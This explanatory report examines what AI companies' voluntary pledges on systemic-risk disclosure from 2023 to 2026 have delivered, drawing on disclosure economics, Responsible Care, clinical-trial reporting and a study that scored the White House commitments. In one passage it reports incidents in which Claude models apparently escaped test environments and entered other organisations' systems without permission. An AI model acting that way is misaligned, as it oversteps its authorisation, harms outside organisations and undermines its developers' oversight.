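# AI companies' disclosure of systemic risks: what voluntary commitments have and have not delivered

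## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

When AI companies disclose systemic risks, they release information about what the most capable AI models can do, how those models affect society and how the companies handle the dangers. They may give this information to governments, investors, outside testers or the public. The law now requires some of this disclosure, especially in the European Union. Since 2023, much of it has depended on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires companies to make and that carry no penalty of their own. Seven American companies made the first major set to the White House in July 2023. Companies have since made others to the governments of Britain, South Korea and India, the G7 group of rich democracies and a second American president. In December 2026, several companies helped launch a set of principles at Buckingham Palace.

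### From training to release

A developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and operate other software. A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, though the group changes over time.

Developers start building a model with very large collections of text, computer code and images. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips adjust these weights for weeks or months, until the model predicts well how a passage continues. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further by rewarding useful answers and completed tasks and discouraging answers to dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power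 can run the model without the developer's permission, so most frontier developers guard the weights closely.

The developer then tests what the model can do, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Many frontier developers work under a safety framework, a published policy in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or halt. An external evaluator, a person or body outside the company, may also test the model or examine the company's practices. An evaluator that checks them against a stated standard is an auditor. On release, the developer opens the model to customers through an app or an online connection, or lets anyone download the weights. It usually publishes a system card (some companies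 call it a model card), which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards.

Customers can question a model and read its system card, but they cannot inspect the training data, the test results that the company left out, or the models that its staff use before release or that it never releases. Companies also limit some models to selected users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and then added another 150 organisations.

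Incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or goes beyond its authorisation, can also happen at a stage that no customer observes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four incidents that Anthropic reported, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An outsider would have had great difficulty reconstructing those events without the company's account.

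Companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy. Describing their defences against theft in full would help thieves, and in 2023 companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined it for the G20 governments as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. The damage spreads by contagion, as when one bank fails to pay another, which then cannot pay a third. Frightened lenders withdraw their money, banks rush to sell assets, and falling prices weaken institutions that had nothing to do with the original loss.

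Writers on AI use "systemic risk" more loosely. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, separates systemic risks from malicious use and malfunctions. Its systemic category covers harms that follow from wide adoption, even when nobody misuses a model and no model malfunctions. Examples include job losses, a market concentrated in a few suppliers, and many services depending on a single model.

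European legislators gave the term a legal definition in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, and it has several conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
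- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build products on a model and sell them on.

Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

An attacker could use an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws to break into a payment program that many banks run. A financial supervisor would want to know whether the damage would spread to other banks. The event would be systemic if several banks could not settle their debts and others stopped lending to them, but not if one bank lost money and absorbed the loss. Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, the break-in would count as malicious use, and the systemic risk would be the dependence of so many institutions on the same program, or on the same AI model to defend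 it.

Under the EU definition, a developer may have a systemic risk to manage before any bank has been attacked, if its model is among the most capable general-purpose models and large-scale attacks with the model's help are reasonably foreseeable. A small specialised program that found the same flaw would fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

In its general sense, systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through a society, market or infrastructure and reaches people other than the product's buyer. The EU's definition is narrower because it sets conditions about the model, so a company can truthfully report that it has met its legal duties on systemic risk without addressing much of the risk in the general sense.

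### Disclosure, transparency and integrity

A disclosure is a piece of information that a company releases to the public, a regulator, investors or an evaluator. Transparency is how much of what outsiders need to know about a company's systems and conduct they can learn from all its disclosures. Integrity is agreement between what the company says it does and what it does. A company can easily have some of these without the rest, though people often treat all three as one virtue.

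In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report of roughly a hundred pages on GPT-4, then its most capable model. The report included a system card with examples of dangerous answers that testers had obtained. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the make-up of its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The company disclosed a great deal but was transparent about very little of how it had built the model. This was not a breach of integrity, because OpenAI stated plainly what it was withholding.

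A company can keep its promise to protect model weights without publishing evidence that it has. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies with indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded questions for measuring a company against a promise or standard. The scores were based only on what the companies had published, and 11 of 16 companies scored zero on this promise. A zero means there was too little public evidence, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a company protects its weights. The researchers point out that a company may have kept its word and published nothing, and that only one of the eight White House commitments was a commitment to report publicly.

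It also matters who receives a disclosure. Information that a company gives an evaluator in confidence may improve the model without informing the public. Investors have a stronger position than most, because under securities law a publicly traded company can face penalties for misleading them about material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important to a decision. Voluntary commitments give people affected by a model no comparable claim.

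### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

| Pledge | Who joined | What they promised | Reporting | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023; extended September 2023 and July 2024 | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | Eight commitments on safety before release, security and public trust | Public reports on models' capabilities, limits and risks; none on how a company carried out the pledge as a whole | Nobody |
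| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries; no company signed | Cooperation between governments on the risks of frontier AI | No duty on companies; governments encouraged them to be open about their plans | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu AI | To assess and manage severe risks and to set thresholds for them | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and public information on how the company applies it, with exceptions for sensitive matters | Nobody; companies were to explain what part outsiders play, if any |
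| G7 reporting framework, February 2025 | Open to any developer of advanced AI; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies were among the first to pledge a report | To report on how they apply the G7's code of conduct of October 2023 | Yes, in answers to a common questionnaire, for companies that choose to take part | Nobody; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without verifying them |
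| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of internal control, audit and board oversight | To a committee of the company's own board | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors, not signatories, including people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten principles for AI that serves people, under human control | None in the announcement | Nobody in the announcement |

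The White House commitments changed as more companies joined. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang and colleagues report that in September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This wording would cover a smaller company's release of its strongest model yet, which the July wording would have left out as long as the model was weaker than GPT-4.

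The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration promised to keep reminding them of their responsibilities. The commitments still stand, although that administration left office in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

Governments signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), although it often appears in lists of company promises. The 28 signatories, as counted in Fox News' *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk* (2023), included both the United States and China. Several developers attended the summit and backed a separate plan for governments to test new models before and after release. Six months later, at Seoul, companies themselves signed a common text that included a deadline.

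India's government introduced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. They cover measuring AI's economic use and testing models across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that joined, alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the part on real-world use is meant to produce evidence for policymakers. That part is a promise about AI's effects, whereas most earlier pledges dealt chiefly with dangers and safeguards.

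The Accord of September 2026 is the only one of the six in which each company agreed to have an outsider check its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

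Membership was also narrower than in 2023. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon, both among the original seven, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The signatories agreed to deadlines in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the 3 December meeting with them, with SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by that January date to review compliance.

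The Dumfries House Principles came out a day after that meeting. King Charles III had gathered AI executives at his Scottish house in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British forum on international affairs, then worked out the text with participants in confidential talks. One principle is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* describes the framework as non-binding and mentions a call for rigorous testing before deployment. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

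It is hard to say who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI, or to whom. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies as contributors' employers and lists no signatories. In the announcement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the Principles, but an executive's welcome is weaker than a signature. Anyone who later accuses a company of breaking the Principles will first have to show that the company adopted them.

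## Why companies are asked to disclose, and why they may not do so unprompted

The argument for disclosure has three premises: developers know more than anyone else about their systems, some of the harm those systems can do falls on people who are not the developers' customers, and those people and their governments cannot act on what they do not know. If these premises hold, developers should disclose what they are building, how it affects society and how they manage its risks.

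A company could accept every step of this argument and still not disclose its risks. A well-known result in economics suggests it would disclose them, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who hides something, but that result depends on conditions that mostly do not hold for AI. In chemicals and medicine, researchers have measured how firms and other organisations behaved when nobody enforced a promise, or even a law.

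### The argument and the objections to it

Maria Eitel wrote in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* (2023) that regulators and governments do not fully understand how AI products work or what risks they create, and that "only companies do". Eitel had joined Nike as its first vice president of corporate responsibility in 1998, when the company had become a symbol of labour exploitation.

The argument for disclosure depends only on developers knowing more about their models than others do, and on several matters they plainly do. Only the developer has the full results of its tests, the records of use across all its customers, and its unreleased models. Developers' own understanding is still limited. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its weights, users keep finding new ones after release, and a hospital knows better than the developer how its doctors use the model. Where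 a developer is ignorant too, outsiders would benefit from learning that nobody has tested for a particular danger.

AI can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. An attacker might, for example, use a model to break into the payment software of a bank that has never bought anything from the model's developer. Companies arguably have good reasons to avoid such harm already, since victims can sue and a disaster would ruin the company's name. But Eitel argues that accountability tends to come after the fact. Her example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. By the time the American government acted, the opioid crisis had already killed many people, and no fine could undo that. Lawsuits are also limited because a victim may be unable to find out which model an attacker used, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

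Companies in the same industry also partly share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry, so an AI developer that cuts corners can hurt its competitors as well as itself. Companies racing for market share may also identify risks correctly and then spend too little on countering them, according to the announcement of the AI Disclosures Project, quoted in Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024). The technologist Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss lead the project at the Social Science Research Council.

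Doctors cannot weigh a drug's dangers if only its manufacturer knows about them. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recounts that the drug company SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later directed the manufacturers of certain antidepressants to include a "black box" warning, its strongest kind, about the risk of suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents.

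Disclosures can work even if most people never read them, provided that a few people with the skill and the time do so and warn the rest. Critics often object that nobody reads disclosures, a ​general case that two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). The objection has force, since many people skip privacy policies and a hundred-page system card is no more inviting. But the few who do read disclosures closely need figures they can compare. O'Reilly complains that disclosures about AI are "haphazard and inconsistent", scattered over research papers, earnings calls and whistleblowers' accounts, so that nobody can easily compare one year with another. Companies could correct this by changing the form of their disclosures.

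Even if the premises hold, it does not follow that a company should publish everything. Developers have three serious reasons for holding back.

One reason companies withhold information is to protect trade secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how a developer trained its model, and OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding such details about GPT-4. Developers would also have less reason to invest in new methods if they had to give them away. Most of what the public needs, however, concerns results and conduct, such as whether the company tested its model's ability to help with weapons, what it found and what it did next. Some information is relevant to both safety and competition. For example, the computing power used in training is a clue to how dangerous a model may be and to how the developer works. A company can give such information to a regulator or an evaluator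 in confidence, but the public then has to trust whoever receives it.

The worry about helping attackers is harder to address, because a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard can be used to defeat it. Software companies usually repair a flaw before describing it, but a weakness in an AI model may have no complete repair, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some details should probably stay within a small group permanently. The company can still disclose that a weakness exists, how serious it is and which authorities it has informed. But when a company withholds a result on security grounds, outsiders cannot tell whether the result is dangerous or just embarrassing.

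Reporting also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a proper report costs $1 million, that is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million a year and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies or base the duty on the amount of computing used to train the model, as the EU does. Either rule can miss harmful models, because a small company can build a dangerous model and a model trained with little computing can still do harm.

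Eitel's own list of what companies should disclose is short. She would have each of them answer five questions within 90 days, and pay painful fines for missing the deadline:

- What unanticipated consequences could AI have?
- How is the company reducing each risk that it has identified?
- What measures can regulators use to monitor those efforts?
- What resources do regulators need for the job?
- How will anyone know that the guardrails are working?

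Three of the five are about how outsiders would check the answers. She evidently did not expect companies to volunteer a useful account that people would believe, and thought "vague voluntary guidelines leave far too much wiggle room".

### When buyers treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that, under certain conditions, almost all sellers disclose the quality of their goods even when no law requires it. The sellers must know the quality, be able to prove it at no cost, and be allowed to stay silent but not to lie.

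CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a process that economists call unravelling. The firm with the best information discloses it, so buyers conclude that a firm that says nothing does not have the best information. The second-best firm then discloses to avoid being grouped with the weaker ones, the third does the same, and so on.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers will pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm discloses, buyers expect the average, 50. Every firm above 50 can get a better price by proving its quality, so it does. The firms that have not disclosed now range from 0 to 50, and their average is 25. Those above 25 then disclose, the average of the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

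Now suppose that disclosure costs 20, for tests, lawyers and staff time. Let x be the quality of the firm that is exactly undecided. If it discloses, it gets its price less the cost, x − 20. If it stays silent, buyers group it with all the firms from 0 to x and pay the average, x/2. The firm is undecided when the two are equal:

x − 20 = x/2, so x = 40.

Every firm below 40 stays silent, and buyers pay 20 for each silent firm's product.

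| Firm's quality | What it gets if it discloses | What it gets if it stays silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | Silence |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | Silence |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Disclosure |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Disclosure |

The cut-off is twice the cost of disclosing. At a cost of 10, firms below 20 stay silent, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm gains by disclosing. Buyers price the silent group correctly, so they do not overpay on average, but they cannot tell a firm at 39 from a firm at 2 if both stay silent. This is a nuisance when the product is merely disappointing, but if the number measured safety, the firm at 2 would be the one everybody most needed to know about.

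### Why the result does not carry over to AI

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can prove what they claim, as a jeweller can by having a diamond weighed. But a developer that says its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is reporting on tests that it designed and ran itself, often on a version that outsiders never saw. The tests may also miss a dangerous ability because the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. If a careless company can make the same claim as a careful one, the claim does little to raise buyers' opinion of either, and the careful company has less reason to pay for thorough testing.

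For companies to disclose voluntarily, buyers also have to care about what is disclosed. Suppose two programming assistants are each worth 70 to a customer, but one is much more useful to hackers. The customer would not be the victim of the attacks and pays 70 for either assistant, so the safer one's developer earns nothing by proving that it is safer. If the proof costs anything, even the best firm does better by staying silent. The example exaggerates a little, because banks and governments that buy AI models worry about attacks themselves, and some employees and investors care how a company behaves. Their concern gives developers some reason to publish, but it covers only part of the harm to everyone else.

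Pressure to disclose unprompted also depends on outsiders treating silence as suspicious, but AI companies often have innocent reasons for silence. A company that publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights, for example, may be withholding the details to keep the weights secure.

The paper described on CLS Blue Sky Blog examines how silence can be safer even for a company with respectable results, if the company does not know what its audience wants to hear. An AI developer has several audiences. News that its model can find serious flaws in software may attract investors but alarm regulators, and the company cannot tell investors without also telling regulators.

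Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, identified another gap in 1985: a firm may have no information to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but that half of all firms have never measured their quality, and that buyers cannot tell these firms from the ones that are hiding a bad result. The unmeasured firms have an average quality of 50, and their presence raises the price that buyers will pay for any silent firm's product. If the measured firms below x also keep quiet, the average of the silent group is

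(50 + x²/200) ÷ (1 + x/100).

A firm that has measured its quality gains by disclosing it only if that quality is higher than this average. The two are equal at a quality of about 41, so every firm that knows it is below 41 stays silent, even though disclosing would cost it nothing. If nine in ten firms had measured their quality, the cut-off would still be about 24.

Dye's point fits AI well because a developer may easily never have measured many of the effects that outsiders ask about. A company that has not studied whether its model deepens users' delusions, for example, has no finding to publish. If another company has studied this and disliked the result, it can stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from companies that never looked. It helps if companies promise to run particular tests, as they do for some dangers in their safety frameworks, because their silence can then no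 longer be explained by their not having looked.

A duty to publish can, on its own, make the problem worse by discouraging firms from finding things out, as Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, showed in 1994. Take a product that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80, and a test that costs 5. If the firm has to publish whatever it finds, testing earns it 50 on average, or 45 after the cost of the test. A firm that does not test gets 50, because buyers know that it has no result to hide. The firm therefore skips the test, and nobody learns what the product is worth. Without the duty, buyers who expect firms to test will assume that a silent firm has found a 20, so the firm does better to test and publish the result if it is 80.

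It matters when an AI developer skips a safety test, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability before release can still add safeguards or hold the model back. A rule that only required developers to publish all their safety tests would reward the one that ran the fewest. The remedy is to require developers to run tests as well as publish the results, so somebody has to decide which tests are worth requiring.

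### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry adopted a large programme of voluntary commitments decades before AI companies did. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

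Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which between them listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures and staff a company should have but not how far it should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outsiders to check the reports and had expelled no member for failing to meet the codes.

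*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had worked. The test was possible because American manufacturers had been reporting each plant's toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year since 1987. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous each was, then compared every plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

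The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was small, at 0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unobserved differences between firms. They therefore advised caution about saying that Responsible Care made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

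Some of the results can be interpreted more favourably. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also found that non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members kept cutting at the same rate. They suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and neighbours' attention to non-members. If so, joining partly protected a company from the pressure that was making others improve.

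Two economists later studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. Because companies chose whether to join, and dirtier ones may have had more reason to, the economists predicted membership from facts that should not themselves affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that those predictors had no other connection with pollution. King and Lenox reached a less negative conclusion, but they also found no evidence that membership reduced emissions.

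Two familiar problems would explain a result like this. Bad performers join for the good name when an association cannot keep them out, and some members adopt the code only on paper, to save effort, when it cannot observe what they do. King and Lenox compare the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another scholar, Joseph Rees, judged highly successful. The institute had fewer companies to watch and the backing of the federal nuclear regulator. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the industry and can find out what each company is doing.

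Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry's defenders replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King, citing a federal government report, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had directly helped to reform Responsible Care. The figures up to 2001 therefore cover the programme when it had no outside checks, which most of the AI pledges made since 2023 also lack.

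The comparison is less comforting for AI, which has no equivalent of the emissions record King and Lenox used. That record was required by law and measured members and non-members in the same units. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without the record, the public would have had only the members' own progress reports and a general impression that the industry was getting cleaner.

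### Clinical trials and an unenforced law

American clinical trials show that a legal duty to disclose may achieve little if nobody enforces it, even though the chemical industry's experience might suggest that such a duty is the answer.

A 2007 law requires organisations that run certain trials of drugs and medical devices to post the results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in 2017 settled the question and allowed the FDA to impose fines of more than $10,000 a day. The first results under the new rules were due in January 2018.

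In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 316,342 trials then on the register against the legal definitions to find which ones had to report results. By September 2019, results were legally due from 4,209 trials. The sponsor (the organisation legally responsible for the trial) had reported on time for 1,722 of them, or 40.9%, and this proportion had not risen since July 2018. Including late reports, 63.8% of the trials had reported, which left 1,523 without any results.

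These figures probably do not overstate the problem by much, because DeVito and colleagues left out any trial whose legal position was unclear. They did not assess the quality of the posted results or check whether sponsors had published results elsewhere.

The odds that a trial complied were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Companies hiding bad news therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the failures. Experience mattered most, with odds nearly twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. This partly supports the worry about small firms, since an organisation that reports often has staff and routines for it. Some sponsors presumably failed to report through neglect, which is easier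 to fix than concealment.

DeVito and colleagues found no public record of any enforcement action under the 2017 rules, though they estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. When they wrote to the regulator, the FDA, an official replied that its aim was "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

Enforcement has since begun, but slowly. As of April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July, the public list of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed the same eight and no fines. The agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

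On 30 March 2026 the FDA also tried a milder and much broader approach, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). DeVito and colleagues had found 36% without results in 2019, but the two counts used different definitions, so the fall may not be real. Nicholas DeVito welcomed the reminders, telling The Good Men Project that notification alone might frighten enough sponsors into reporting to raise the reporting rate considerably.

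The law did work well for one group of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) examined the trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors posted results for 10 of 101 trials before the law applied and for all 41 afterwards. Among the earlier trials, those without positive findings were more likely to go unpublished. All 72 with positive findings were published without a misleading interpretation, but of the other 29, ten were never published and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. Under the law, sponsors published all six trials without positive findings, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

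There are few later trials, and they are not typical of the register. Each supported a drug that its maker was asking the FDA to approve, and sponsors posted 32 of the 41 results within 30 days of the approval. A company seeking approval has a lot to lose by annoying the agency, even if it never imposes a fine. A university department that finished a small trial years ago wants nothing from the FDA and, until the reminders went out, had little reason to think anyone there had noticed.

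## How to turn a pledge into a test and score it

DeVito and colleagues could count how many clinical trials had their results reported on time because American law specifies which results sponsors must report and by when. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are much less definite. For example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product, but the text does not specify what powers those teams should have. Anyone checking whether a company kept this promise must first decide what would count as keeping it.

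Wang and colleagues made these decisions for all eight commitments and all 16 signatories. They published their criteria and the reason for each score, so readers can check their judgements and adapt the method to other pledges.

### From eight promises to 480 scores

The researchers first split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text the companies had accepted. The promise on red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company's own staff do it, whether outside experts do it, and whether it covers every danger on the White House's list, which includes biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. Yes-or-no questions lose detail, as the researchers admit, but they leave scorers less room for judgement than a scale would. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, works the same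 way, while the AI Safety Index relies on experts to award letter grades.

Wang and colleagues then chose to accept as evidence only documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outsiders' analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta. They collected documents by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They read the pages it found.

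Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators gives 480 pairs of company and indicator. Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, with a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score for each. The researchers call the 75.6% "substantial agreement", which is slightly generous. About half of the final scores are ones, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about half the pairs, so 75.6% is roughly midway between guesswork and full agreement. The researchers say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreements.

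Finally, they added up each company's ones and divided by 30. Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting, which has seven, gets three and a half times the weight of third-party reporting of flaws, which has two. Google scores higher than Microsoft under this method, 77% to 73%, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if every commitment counts equally instead.

Commitment seven shows how much judgement the first step requires. Its title is about research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the text below it, companies "commit generally" to five things, and the researchers turned four of them into indicators.

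| Promise | What earned a point | Examples | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowering trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources and authority to deal with risks | Google and Inflection passed. Adobe failed because it described an AI ethics team but gave no clear evidence of its powers | 2 of 16 |
| Advancing AI safety research | Research, or research tools, for safeguards and safety tests | Scale AI passed with a test of models' knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Adobe failed because its research was on fairness | 12 of 16 |
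| Advancing privacy | Work on privacy risks in generated text or in stored user data | Amazon passed with research on private text generation. The researchers found no evidence for Anthropic | 10 of 16 |
| Protecting children | Work with child-protection bodies, or tools against the use of AI for exploitation | Meta passed with two partnerships. The researchers found no evidence for Scale AI | 11 of 16 |

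Amazon earned three of the four points, so it scored 75% on this commitment. Adobe earned only the point for protecting children and scored 25%. A different team could reasonably have given Adobe 50%, since the commitment's title mentions bias and Adobe had researched it. The fifth promise, to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI", has no indicator.

Meta's point for protecting children is also debatable. The researchers awarded it for work with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They came to doubt whether commitments this broad mean much.

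### What the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper's results give an average of 53.3%, but the abstract on Wang and colleagues' publication page gives 52%.

Each of the top four companies is one indicator ahead of the next. With 117 disputed pairs, their order means little, but the gap between them and the companies below 40% is too wide to dismiss for the same reason.

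Scores varied even more between commitments. The average was 92% for marking or tracing AI-made images and sound, 64% for public reporting, 35% for red-teaming and 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The security of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Both weight-security figures count Palantir as a zero, but the paper's indicator-by-indicator table shows it with all three points. Using the table's score, the average is 23%, which is still the lowest, and ten companies are at zero.

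The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months probably made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

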